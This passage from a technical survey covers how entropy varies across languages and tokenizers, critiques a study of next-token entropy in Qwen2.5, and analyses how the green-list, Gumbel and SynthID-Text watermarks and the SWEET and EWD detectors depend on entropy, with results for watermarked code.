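In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) compared information per syllable with speaking speed. They recorded 170 people reading versions of the same 15 short texts in 17 languages. From separate written collections, they calculated the entropy of a syllable given the previous syllable in the same word, which ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. Languages with less information per syllable tended to be spoken faster (correlation −0.71). Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gave an average of 39.15 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.10.

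The compensation is only partial, since information rates still varied by 13.0% around their mean, compared with 17.3% for speech rates. The estimate of 39 bits per second is probably well above the true rate, because it uses only one syllable of context, which captures a small part of what makes speech predictable. Still, the experiment shows that entropy per unit is a poor guide to the total, because languages with less information in each unit tend to use more units.

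### Word order and grammatical choice

In the shuffling experiment, "word order" covers every effect of context, including topics and fixed phrases, so it is broader than the freedom to rearrange a sentence. *Interactions Among Morphology, Word Order, and Syntactic Directionality* (2025) measured this freedom in 55 languages as the entropy of their sentence patterns. It found the freest order in Lithuanian, which has the most extensive case system of any Indo-European language. Chinese and Vietnamese belong to language branches with more rigid order.

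Free word order could add entropy by allowing a sentence to start with either the subject or the object. Case endings help make this freedom possible by marking which noun is the subject and which is the object, so comparing Lithuanian with Chinese would mix the effects of word order and inflection.

In *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) measured grammatical choice to decide where a watermark should be strongest. They labelled each word in large text collections with its part of speech, then calculated the entropy of the next label given the preceding ones. In English, the word after an article and an adjective, as in "a quiet", is almost always a noun. After a Korean noun with an object marker, the next word may be a verb, an adverb or the start of a phrase describing another noun. The points in a sentence where grammar allows a choice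 therefore differ between languages. The researchers divided each entropy by the largest value possible for the labels seen in that context, so their scores do not give the total number of bits in a sentence.

### How hard languages are to predict

Research on language models has produced conflicting evidence about whether inflection makes a language harder to predict. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, trained models on European Parliament debates in 21 languages, both as written and with every word replaced by its dictionary form, which removes inflection. They argued that inflection was the main reason some languages were harder to predict, but cautioned that their results could not separate weaknesses of the models from real differences in information.

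In a follow-up, *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, Mielke and colleagues (2019) added 106 Bibles in 62 languages and could not reproduce the link to inflection. In the parliamentary debates, the languages seemed more similar when the models used parts of words instead of characters, and their order of difficulty changed. Which language seems harder therefore depends partly on the units a model uses.

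Koplenig and colleagues tested whether languages keep a similar entropy ranking from one text collection to another. They used a compression program that predicts each symbol from up to 32 preceding ones, and applied it to 41 collections covering 2,069 languages. The median correlation between rankings was 0.74 for words and 0.59 for characters, whereas it would be near zero if the differences between languages were noise.

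They also reduced the words in 16 translations of the European constitution to their dictionary forms. The resulting word-level ranking of languages still had a median correlation of 0.56 with those from the other collections, so inflection cannot explain all of the differences. However, the differences depend heavily on the unit, as the median correlation between a ranking by words and a ranking by characters was only 0.37.

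*Complexity trade-offs and equi-complexity in natural languages* (Bentz, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2022) combined 28 measures of complexity for 80 languages and found almost no difference in overall complexity, although the languages did differ in word formation and sentence structure. This is compatible with consistent differences in entropy, because languages can differ in one measure and still be similar in overall complexity. For watermarks, hidden messages and uncertainty estimates, entropy matters more than overall complexity.

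Training also affects which languages look predictable. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, trained small models on the same UN documents in six languages. On the same test sentences, Russian was the second easiest to predict when each language had its own model, but the languages written in Latin letters were the easiest when all six shared one model. Surprisal per token was also noticeably higher for every language in the shared model.

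Commercial models are also trained on far more English than most other languages. A model that is weak in a language may spread its probability over continuations that a native speaker would reject. That would raise its entropy without giving it more good continuations, much as a high temperature did for StarCoder's programs. The model might instead fall back on a few familiar phrases, which would lower its entropy. Surprisal on human text cannot distinguish these cases, so a direct comparison has to measure the distributions the model samples from.

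### The "Randomness Floor" study

Hryszko made such a comparison in April 2026. The study uses a normalised measure called entropic deviation:

D = 1 − H / log V

H is the entropy of the next-token distribution and V is the vocabulary size. D is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and 1 when one token is certain, so a higher D means lower entropy. Hryszko had Qwen2.5 32B, an instruction-tuned model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, continue Wikipedia text in five languages at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The multilingual part of the study has 2,400 generated texts.

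English had the most entropy, followed by Japanese, Chinese, Polish and Arabic. The first two columns of figures below are Hryszko's, and the others are calculated from them. Bits per token is H = (1 − D) log₂ V, and bits per character is H multiplied by tokens per character.

| Language | D | Tokens per character | Implied bits per token | Implied bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.329 | 0.221 | 11.55 | 2.6 |
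| Japanese | 0.388 | 0.747 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| Chinese | 0.395 | 0.750 | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| Polish | 0.401 | 0.352 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Arabic | 0.408 | 0.413 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

In separate tests with different kinds of English prompts, code was the most concentrated domain in all three main transformer models. D was between 0.356 and 0.361 for code and between 0.327 and 0.342 for news, fiction and Wikipedia.

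These results are implausibly high. An entropy of 11.55 bits is equivalent to choosing each token from about 3,000 equally likely options. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 Large had only about 4.5 bits per token even when sampling from its full distribution. In Erdogan and colleagues' tokenizer experiments, the frequencies of English tokens without any context gave at most about 10.5 bits, although the vocabulary was smaller. The implied 2.6 bits per English character is twice Shannon's upper limit of 1.3 bits per letter.

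The spread of the values points to a fault in the measurements. D averaged 0.338 for the three transformers on meaningful prompts, and its standard deviation within a text averaged 0.44. For a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean m, the standard deviation cannot exceed

√(m(1 − m))

Values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.338 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.473, which would require every value to be exactly 0 or 1. A standard deviation of 0.44 is so close to this limit that most values must be near 0 or 1. Roughly two-thirds of the positions would then have an almost uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and a model that sampled from such distributions would write gibberish.

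One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the software failed to record the scores at many positions and treated all tokens there as equally likely. That would also fit the finding that temperature had almost no effect on the transformers, since a uniform distribution stays uniform at any temperature. Another figure is also puzzling, because the study lists an average of 1,996 different tokens per English text but describes its texts as about 500 tokens long.

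Hryszko also argues that the tokenizer does not cause the differences between languages, because the rank correlation between D and fertility is only 0.10. The published values in the table give 0.20, which is also weak. But five languages are too few to rule out a relationship, and tokens per character is an unsuitable measure of fertility across scripts. Among the three languages with alphabetic scripts, D rises with fertility, from English to Polish to Arabic. D also rises with fertility from Japanese to Chinese, though their fertilities are almost equal. Cutting text into more tokens would produce this pattern if it lowered the entropy of each token.

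A second argument is that English and Polish differ in D even though they share the same 104,969 vocabulary entries. However, Polish needs 59% more tokens per character than English, and this higher fertility could account for at least part of the gap.

The absolute values are therefore unusable. The ordering of the languages is weak evidence, since it comes from one model and a fault in the measurements could have affected some languages more than others. Even if the figures were correct, the ordering would depend on the unit, because English would have the most entropy per token and the least per character. The result for code is more credible because it agrees with independent measurements, but the study greatly understates the gap between code and prose.

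### Do richer sets of synonyms raise entropy?

A language with many synonyms might seem to give a model more choice at each token. Shannon's rule for successive choices shows when this would be true. If a model first settles on a meaning and then on a word for it, the total entropy is

H(word) = H(meaning) + H(word | meaning)

This holds as long as each word has only one of the possible meanings. The last term is the average entropy of the choice among synonyms. Two equally likely synonyms, such as "big" and "large", contribute 1 bit. If the model uses one of them 90% of the time, they contribute 0.47 bits. Adding a third synonym, so that the model uses the three 89%, 10% and 1% of the time, would raise this to 0.55 bits. The number of synonyms in a dictionary therefore matters much less than how evenly the model uses them.

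Averaging can also hide the effect. One even choice between two synonyms adds 0.05 bits per token to a 20-token sentence. In the earlier example, a second language needed 40 tokens instead of 20 and had half the entropy per token. To make up for this through synonyms alone, it would need 40 extra such choices, one per token.

None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of synonyms on entropy. Entropy calculated from word frequencies also depends on inflected forms, names and subject matter. Park and colleagues measure choices between parts of speech, so an adjective with ten synonyms counts the same as one with none.

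Poelman and de Lhoneux ran the closest experiment, a test of paraphrases. They used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four human translations into German. Two of the four were written to reword the other translations as much as possible. Separate English and German models scored the sentences. The four sets of translations averaged between 2.09 and 2.20 bits per character, compared with 2.27 for English, so German looked slightly more predictable.

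The choice of translation could reverse this result. German averaged 1.82 bits per character with the most predictable version of every sentence and 2.44 with the least predictable, which made it look harder to predict than English. For half of the sentences, the English value lay between those of the German versions. Wording can therefore affect predictability more than the difference between the two languages does, even when the meaning stays the same.

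This still doesn't show whether German has more usable synonyms than English. The paraphrases also changed grammar and word order, and the test measured how surprising each wording was, not how a model would divide its probability among them. A direct test would sample many answers to the same questions in several languages and group them by meaning, as is done when measuring semantic entropy. Subtracting the entropy over meanings from the entropy over wordings would leave the part due to wording alone. Researchers would then need to separate synonyms from changes in grammar and word order, and compare total entropy per answer so that fertility didn't distort the results.

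## How a watermark's strength depends on entropy

At each position, the three best-known text watermarks all begin by combining a secret key with the last few tokens to seed a pseudorandom number generator. The generator's numbers look random to anyone without the key, and they influence which token comes next. A detector with the key can later recompute the numbers from the text, without the model or the prompt, and test whether the tokens fit them better than they would by chance.

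All three watermarks weaken as entropy falls, but how fast depends on how each design uses these numbers.

### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) uses the pseudorandom numbers to split the vocabulary at each step into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list. In the simplest version, the sampler never picks a red token. That makes the watermark easy to find, but the model can't write "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is red. The main version therefore allows red tokens but adds a bias δ to the score of each green token before the softmax. A bias of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. The bias strongly affects which token is picked when many tokens have similar scores, but has very little effect when one token is nearly certain.

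The detector counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens in a text are green, the z-score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count in unmarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly used a threshold of z = 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed.

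Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and the bias is 2. Suppose also that every token is free, meaning that the model has many similarly likely options and the green ones hold about half the probability before the bias. The bias raises their share to

e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881

The expected z-score is then (0.881 − 0.5)T / (0.5√T), or 0.762√T, which reaches 4 at about 28 tokens.

Now suppose that only one token in ten is free and the model is certain of the rest. The bias has no effect on a certain token, which is green half the time by chance. The average green share is 0.1 × 0.881 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.538, and the expected z-score is 0.0762√T. It takes about 2,760 tokens to reach 4. (At these lengths, about half of the watermarked texts would pass the threshold, so reliable detection needs somewhat more.)

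If a share f of the tokens is free, the required text length T is about 28/f² tokens, so a tenth as many free choices means a hundred times as much text. The square appears because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while the random variation grows only with √T.

The longer text contains 276 free tokens, although 28 were enough in the shorter one. More are needed because each forced token adds a random green or red result to the count. A detector that could skip the forced tokens would need only about 280 tokens in total. Researchers have built entropy-aware detectors for code based on this idea.

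### Spike entropy

Real tokens are rarely completely free or completely forced. To cover the cases in between, Kirchenbauer and colleagues defined the spike entropy of a distribution:

S = Σ p_i / (1 + m p_i)

The modulus m depends on the watermark's settings:

m = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1))

With half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2, m is 0.762. Spike entropy is then 0.568 when one token is certain and approaches 1 when the probability is spread over many tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved that the expected share of green tokens is at least

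S × γe^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1))

which is 0.881 × S at these settings. The formula gives 0.5 for a certain token and 0.881 for a free one, matching the two cases above.

They tested the bound on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, using about 500 continuations of news articles, of around 200 tokens each. The average spike entropy was 0.807, which guarantees an average of at least 142.2 green tokens. The measured average was 159.5, well above the roughly 128 needed for z = 4, and the detector flagged 98.4% of the texts. It missed only texts in the quarter with the lowest spike entropy and flagged all 375 others.

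Published detection failures include a near-copy of a memorised news article, with a spike entropy of 0.58 and a z-score of −1.13, and a text full of dates and times in a fixed format, with a z-score of 2.40. Spike entropy sets only a lower bound on the expected z-score, so it doesn't predict the score precisely. For example, a text with a spike entropy of 0.68 scored 12.73, higher than the 11.88 for a text with a spike entropy of 0.77.

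A stronger bias can partly compensate for low entropy. At the same threshold, the detection rate was 76.7% with a bias of 1 and 99.6% with a bias of 5. The drawback is that the sampler picks green tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

### The Gumbel sampler

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, outlined a different design in 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. It leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the random numbers that the sampler uses, which makes it a form of keyed sampling. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the algorithm with proofs.

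The generator gives each token i in the vocabulary a pseudorandom number r_i between 0 and 1. The sampler then picks the token with the largest value of

r_i^(1/p_i)

where p_i is the token's probability. Suppose two tokens have probability 0.5 each and receive the numbers 0.3 and 0.8. Squaring them gives 0.09 and 0.64, so the second token wins. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the first token's value is about 0.3, while the second's is 0.8 to the power of 100, which is practically zero. The first token wins despite its lower number.

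This rule picks each token with exactly its original probability, averaged over the random numbers, because −ln(r_i)/p_i behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate p_i. The token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i) is the one with the shortest waiting time. The chance that event i happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is p_i because the rates are probabilities and sum to 1. The method takes its name from an equivalent formula that adds Gumbel-distributed random numbers to the log probabilities.

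The detector looks up the number r that belongs to each token in the text and adds up

−ln(1 − r)

In unmarked text r is uniformly random, so each token contributes 1 on average. In watermarked text, the winning tokens tend to have high values of r. With two equally likely tokens, the winner's r is the larger of two random numbers, and its expected contribution is 1 + 1/2. With n equally likely tokens, the expected contribution is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows roughly like the logarithm of n. A token with probability 1 wins whatever its r is, so it contributes 1 on average, as in unmarked text.

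*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) gives bounds for any distribution. If H is the total entropy over the T steps, measured in nats, the expected score lies between

T + (π²/6 − 1)H and T + H

The constant π²/6 − 1 is about 0.645, so each bit of entropy adds at least 0.447 to the score. Fernandez and colleagues earlier proved a lower bound with the same constant, but their guarantee is weaker because their entropy term uses p ln(1/p) for each chosen token instead of ln(1/p).

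For the even pair in the background section (0.5 and 0.5), watermarking raises the expected score per token by 0.5 above that of unmarked text, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 0.447. For the uneven pair (0.99 and 0.01), the increase is 0.048, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 0.036. Most of that increase comes from the rare token, which is chosen only when its number is very close to 1 and then has an expected score of about 5.2. From the even pair to the uneven pair, the increase falls about tenfold, while entropy falls twelvefold.

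### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind. Google uses it in Gemini and, according to Blopig, Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude.

The sampler picks each token through a knockout tournament with m layers. It first draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution, so a likely token can appear many times. The pseudorandom numbers give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each layer. In the first layer, the sampler pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher first-layer score from each pair, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with the winners in each later layer, using that layer's scores, until one token is left.

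With 30 layers, the default according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), a literal tournament would need more than a billion candidates for each token. A formula gives the same result without drawing them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, write one layer as

new p_i = p_i × (1 + g_i − q)

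where g_i is the token's score in that layer and q is the total probability of all tokens with a score of 1. The program applies this once per layer and then draws a single token.

The detector averages the token scores over all m layers and T positions. For unmarked text, this average has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√(mT)). With 30 layers and 200 tokens, the standard deviation is about 0.0065, so an average of 0.526 gives z = 4.

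The strength of one layer follows from the collision probability C, since the two candidates in a match are independent draws. With probability C, they are identical. The winner's score is then a fair coin flip, with an expected value of 1/2. With probability 1 − C they differ, and the winner scores 1 unless both candidates have a 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected score is therefore

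C × 1/2 + (1 − C) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

The even pair gives 0.625 and the uneven pair gives 0.505. The gain over unmarked text is proportional to 1 − C, so it falls by a factor of 25, from 0.125 to 0.00495.

A green list with a small bias δ behaves almost identically to a tournament layer. If the green tokens have total probability q, the bias raises it by about δq(1 − q). If the tokens with a score of 1 have total probability q, a tournament layer raises it by q(1 − q). Averaged over random lists, q(1 − q) is (1 − C)/4. The two methods treat individual tokens differently, which affects text quality.

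### How layers use up entropy

Each layer leaves less choice for the next. With the even pair, the two tokens have the same first-layer score half the time, and their probabilities don't change. Otherwise, the probability of the higher-scoring token rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The expected gain in score is 0.125 in the first layer, 0.109 in the second and 0.097 in the third. With the uneven pair, the gain is much smaller and falls only slightly, from 0.00495 in the first layer to 0.00489 in the third.

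Dathathri and colleagues showed that their tournament always causes this loss unless one token is already certain, because each layer raises the expected collision probability. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) extends the result to all existing watermarks that stack distortion-free layers. It therefore proposes weakening each layer, and reports that this improved both detection and resistance to edits.

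Over many layers, the tournament's total gain depends more on entropy than on 1 − C. For two-token distributions, each layer removes an average of 0.75 to 1 bit of entropy per unit of gain, approaching 1 bit for very uneven pairs. Once no entropy is left, the total gain is therefore 1 to 1.33 times the original entropy in bits. That is at least 1 for the even pair and at most 0.11 for the uneven pair, a difference of roughly 9 to 16 times, whereas the gain from a single layer differs by 25 times.

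More layers do not always help, though. Once earlier layers have used up nearly all the entropy, further layers add hardly any watermark signal, but their random scores still count in a plain average.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares the three designs on texts in which every token is a choice from the same pair. The gain is the expected increase in score per token over unmarked text, and the length is the point at which the expected z-score reaches 4. The gains are on different scales because the Gumbel score varies twice as much in unmarked text as the other two scores.

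| Design | Gain, 0.5 / 0.5 | Gain, 0.99 / 0.01 | Reduction | Tokens, 0.5 / 0.5 | Tokens, 0.99 / 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, half green, bias 2 | 0.190 | 0.0170 | 11-fold | 110 | 13,800 |
| One tournament layer | 0.125 | 0.00495 | 25-fold | 256 | 163,000 |
| Gumbel score | 0.5 | 0.0483 | 10-fold | 64 | 6,860 |

Detecting the green-list watermark takes 110 tokens here, compared with 28 when the model could choose every token freely. With only two options, both are on the same list half the time, and the bias then has no effect.

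Entropy falls twelvefold between the pairs, but the required length grows by a factor of 107 for the Gumbel score, 125 for the green list and 638 for a single layer. We therefore can't work out how many tokens a detector needs from a text's average entropy alone. Sampling settings also matter, because watermarks act on the distribution that remains after temperature and cut-offs are applied. Top-p sampling at 0.95, for example, removes the less likely token of the uneven pair, so the watermark has no choice left to influence.

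Fernandez and colleagues found that a watermark was easier to detect at higher temperatures. They sent 1,000 requests to Guanaco-7B, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA, and set the false-positive rate at 1 in 100,000. The detector scored about 150 tokens per answer. When the four preceding tokens seeded the random numbers, the detector found the Gumbel watermark in 43% of answers at temperature 0.8, 71% at 1.0 and 80% at 1.1.

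It is less clear whether the Gumbel sampler or SynthID-Text's full tournament is easier to detect. Dathathri and colleagues compared them on answers from Gemma and Mistral models and found that SynthID-Text was detected more often at a false-positive rate of 1%, with the biggest lead at low entropy. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) cite a later large-scale comparison in which the Gumbel sampler had the best balance of detectability and quality. Their own watermark for Meta, which builds on the Gumbel sampler, also beat SynthID-Text on Qwen3.5-27B, but its improved detector may explain part of its lead.

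The Gumbel sampler does slightly better in the two-token examples. Its expected z-score is 0.50√T for the even pair and 0.048√T for the uneven pair, while a 30-layer tournament scored with a plain average can reach at most 0.48√T and 0.039√T. Any advantage of SynthID-Text must therefore come from something these examples leave out, such as distributions with more tokens or a better scoring rule. Dathathri and colleagues found that some other scoring rules worked better than the plain average.

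All these calculations assume that each token is scored with new random numbers. In repetitive text, the same few tokens often precede the same next token, so the detector counts one chance result many times. Fernandez and colleagues tested this on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten different keys and found far more false positives than the z-scores implied. The test gave one unmarked passage with repeated list formatting only a 1 in 10²¹ chance of scoring as high as it did.

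They largely fixed the problem by using exact probabilities instead of the normal approximation and by scoring each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. Skipping repeats loses little signal, because repeated text usually has low entropy, but it leaves the detector less text to score.

### Why an undetectable watermark needs entropy

A better design can't remove the need for entropy altogether. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) call a watermark undetectable if no efficient test can tell the watermarked model from the original without the key, even when the tester can choose any prompts and adapt them to earlier answers. If a model always gives the same answer to some prompt, a watermark would have to change that answer, and anyone could notice the change without the key.

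To make this precise, they define the empirical entropy of a response x:

H_e(x) = −log₂ Pr(x)

The empirical entropy of a response x is its total surprisal, −log Pr(x), where Pr(x) is the probability that the original model gives exactly that response to the prompt.

A short argument shows how much of it a watermark needs. Suppose a response has b bits of empirical entropy, so the original model gives it with probability 2^(−b). An undetectable watermark must leave that probability practically unchanged. The detector must also rarely flag text that has nothing to do with the key, since a person could have written the same words. If its false-positive rate is at most f, no more than a share f of all possible keys would make it flag this response. The chance that the model gives the response and the detector flags it is therefore at most f. Dividing by 2^(−b) shows that the detector can flag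 at most a share

f × 2^b

of the occasions on which the response appears. To catch it every time, b must be at least log₂(1/f). For the false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 used above, that is about 15 bits.

The Gumbel detector needs much more. It needs 64 tokens for the even pair, which contain 64 bits of entropy, and 6,860 tokens for the uneven pair, which contain about 550 bits. A watermark is harder to detect when the same amount of entropy is spread over a longer text.

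The entropy condition applies to each response, so a high average across responses isn't enough. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a fixed refusal half the time and with a long, varied essay otherwise. The average entropy is high, but the refusal has an empirical entropy of only 1 bit, so an undetectable scheme can hardly ever watermark it.

Christ and colleagues first describe a simple watermark that shows how entropy can be enough to make watermarking possible. A keyed function turns any text into a string of k bits, and the program keeps generating complete responses until one gives k zeros. The detector checks for the zeros. With k = 10, about 1 in 1,024 unrelated texts would pass by chance, and the program would need 1,024 attempts on average. This only works if every possible response is so unlikely that the program practically never generates the same one twice.

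Their main construction avoids the repeated attempts. The program starts with ordinary sampling and adds up the surprisal of the tokens. Once the total is high enough, the program uses the text so far as the seed for the pseudorandom numbers that choose the remaining tokens. The opening is so unlikely to recur that a user can't look for patterns by comparing answers with the same seed. If a response is too predictable to reach the threshold, it stays unmarked.

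This watermark reliably marks responses whose empirical entropy is on the order of λ√L, where L is the response's length and λ is a security parameter that also sets the key's length. The required entropy grows with the square root of the response's length, as in the green-list example, where a text 100 times as long needed 10 times as many free tokens.

### What "distortion-free" means

A watermark is distortion-free for single tokens if, averaged over all keys, it picks every next token with the model's original probability. The Gumbel sampler and the tournament with two candidates per match both meet this condition. Tournaments with more candidates per match produce a stronger signal but distort the probabilities.

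The green list is not distortion-free. With the uneven pair and a bias of 2, the rare token appears 2.3% of the time on average instead of 1%, because its probability rises much more when it alone is green than it falls when it alone is red. Contrary to what Fernandez and colleagues write, the bias averages out over keys only in special cases, such as when all the options are equally likely.

Their benchmarks fit the calculation. Across six tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 20.5 without a watermark. With one preceding token as the seed, the average stayed at 20.5 with the Gumbel sampler but fell to 19.1 with a green list at a bias of 1. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the green list lowered the average only from 32.6 to 32.2.

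The condition averages over keys, but a real service may use the same key for a long time. With a fixed key, the Gumbel sampler always gives the same answer to the same prompt under the same settings. A user who asked it to choose between two equally good names would get the same one every time, although half of all keys would give the other name. The tournament still ends with a random draw, but each layer reduces the variety of the output. Both designs create the signal by making the choice more predictable to someone who knows the key.

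A watermark can preserve each token's probability without preserving the probability of a whole text. If the same few tokens occur twice in an answer, they produce the same pseudorandom numbers both times, so the token chosen after the second occurrence depends on the one chosen after the first. The Gumbel sampler can then get stuck repeating the same text.

Dathathri and colleagues therefore distinguish stronger versions of the condition, which preserve the probability of a complete response or even of several responses together. SynthID-Text preserves the probability of a single response by turning the watermark off whenever the preceding tokens have already served as a seed in that response. To preserve the joint probability of several responses, it must also store the seeds from earlier ones. Both measures leave more tokens unmarked, and even the single-response version reduces variety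 between answers. Sander and colleagues restore some variety by switching at random between two keys, which weakens the signal slightly.

Even these stronger versions do not make a watermark undetectable in the sense of Christ and colleagues, who point out that Aaronson's guarantee holds only if nobody sees two outputs that share a long enough passage. Someone who suspects a Gumbel watermark could send the same prompt repeatedly and notice that the answers never vary. The main construction of Christ and colleagues avoids this repetition because it begins each answer with genuinely random sampling, so repeated prompts lead to different seeds.

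## Watermarking code and mathematics

Predictable text causes two problems for watermarks. Forced tokens outnumber the few that carry the watermark, which makes it harder to detect. Also, a bias strong enough to change a nearly certain token will sometimes replace the only correct one, and one wrong token can break a program or spoil a calculation.

Lee and colleagues give an example from HumanEval of a watermark breaking code. After `return`, StarCoder's most likely next token was `sum`, which the human-written solution also uses. The watermark had put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list. The sampler picked `mean`, and the program failed.

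A weaker bias would have damaged the code less but made the watermark harder to detect. A detection rate for code therefore means little without the pass rate, the share of generated programs that pass the benchmark's tests.

### Detection rates and pass rates

Lee and colleagues measured both quantities on HumanEval and two other Python benchmarks, MBPP (500 short problems) and DS-1000 (1,000 data-science problems). They compared the green-list watermark with their own variant, SWEET, which skips predictable tokens. They tried a range of settings for each watermark and reported two: the one with the best detection for a loss of roughly 10% of the pass rate, and the one with the best pass rate among settings with an AUC of at least 0.9. AUC is the probability that a watermarked program scores above a human-written one.

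Each cell in the table gives the pass rate, then the detection rate at a false-positive rate below 5%.

| Benchmark | No watermark | Green list, small loss | Green list, AUC ≥ 0.9 | SWEET, small loss | SWEET, AUC ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% / 40.2% | 25.3% / 65.2% | 32.6% / 83.5% | 32.6% / 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% / 17.8% | 24.2% / 71.8% | 33.8% / 59.0% | 33.2% / 54.8% |
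| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% / 15.2% | 8.6% / 79.3% | 23.7% / 38.4% | 18.8% / 64.9% |

When the green-list watermark reduced code quality only slightly, its detector missed most of the watermarked programs. When the watermark reached an AUC of 0.9, the number of working programs fell by 24% on HumanEval, 36% on MBPP and 67% on DS-1000, and the detector still missed between a fifth and a third of the watermarked programs.

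Keyed sampling keeps the model's probabilities, so it shows the effect of dilution without damaging the code. Lee and colleagues tested one such watermark, EXP-EDIT, on HumanEval. At temperature 0.2, the pass rate was 33.6%, as good as without a watermark, but the detector flagged only 8.5% of the programs, barely above the allowed false positive rate. At temperature 1 with no cut-off, the detector flagged 42.7%, but the pass rate fell to 19.3%. The higher temperature caused that drop, since unwatermarked programs fail about as often at these settings.

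Watermarks are easier to detect in longer programs. On ClassEval, a set of 100 problems that ask for a whole Python class, the human solutions average 352 tokens, compared with 57 in the three benchmarks above. The green-list detector found 84% of the generated classes and SWEET's found 92%. The share of problems solved within five attempts fell from 14% to 12% with the green-list watermark and 13% with SWEET, a difference of only one or two problems.

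### Skipping the predictable tokens

SWEET (selective watermarking via entropy thresholding) computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step and applies the green-list bias only if the entropy is above a threshold. The detector recomputes the entropies and counts green tokens only at positions above the same threshold. Skipping low-entropy tokens limits both the damage to the generated code and the dilution of the watermark signal during detection.

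In the earlier example with one free token in ten, counting every token took about 2,760 tokens to reach an expected z-score of 4. A detector that scores only the free tokens has T/10 of them, each as informative as in a text where every token is free:

z = 0.762 √(T/10) = 0.241 √T

This reaches 4 at about 280 tokens, of which 28 are free. The required length now grows as 1/f, where f is the share of free tokens, instead of 1/f².

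Skipping tokens can also backfire, because a token just below the threshold may still carry some signal. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when skipping improves the guaranteed z-score. In simplified form, the share of tokens that the detector keeps must be larger than

(average surplus over all tokens / average surplus over kept tokens)²

where the surplus is how far a token's chance of being green exceeds the chance level. In the example the ratio is 1/10, so its square is 1/100, and the detector keeps 10% of the tokens, well above that limit. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, raising the threshold improved the pass rate, while detection first improved and then worsened as too few watermarked tokens remained.

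Concentrating the watermark in high-entropy tokens makes it easier to remove from code, because many of those tokens are names. When Lee and colleagues replaced every variable name in 273 watermarked MBPP programs with a random string, SWEET's AUC fell to about 0.8. Renaming variables doesn't change what a program does, so an attacker can do this without breaking the code.

### Weighting tokens by entropy

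A threshold treats a token just above it the same as one with hundreds of plausible alternatives. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, replaced it with weights. Their detector, EWD, works on ordinary green-list text, so it reduces dilution but does nothing about damage. It computes

z = (W_green − γ Σ w_i) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ w_i²)

Here w_i is the weight of token i, and W_green is the total weight of the green tokens. A token's weight is its spike entropy minus the lowest possible spike entropy, so a token to which the model gives probability 1 has a weight of zero.

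The expected z-score is highest when each token's weight is proportional to its expected surplus. With half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2, the bound by Kirchenbauer and colleagues guarantees a surplus of at least 0.881S − 0.5, or 0.881 × (S − 0.568), where S is the spike entropy and 0.568 is its minimum. EWD's weights are therefore proportional to the guaranteed surplus. Weighting gives the same result as a perfect threshold in the one-in-ten example, because all the free tokens are alike, but it helps when tokens fall between the two extremes.

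Lu and colleagues ran three detectors on the same watermarked texts, which were programs generated by StarCoder and news articles generated by OPT-1.3B. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | HumanEval | MBPP | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green-list count | 33.1% | 11.5% | 98.5% |
| SWEET's threshold | 45.5% | 40.9% | 100% |
| EWD's weights | 46.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

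Weighting tokens by entropy detected the watermark in about five times as many MBPP programs as the plain count did, but in only slightly more HumanEval programs than an entropy threshold did. The gap between code and news is probably partly due to length, since the news articles had about 200 tokens each and a program needed only 15 to be included.

### When the detector misjudges entropy

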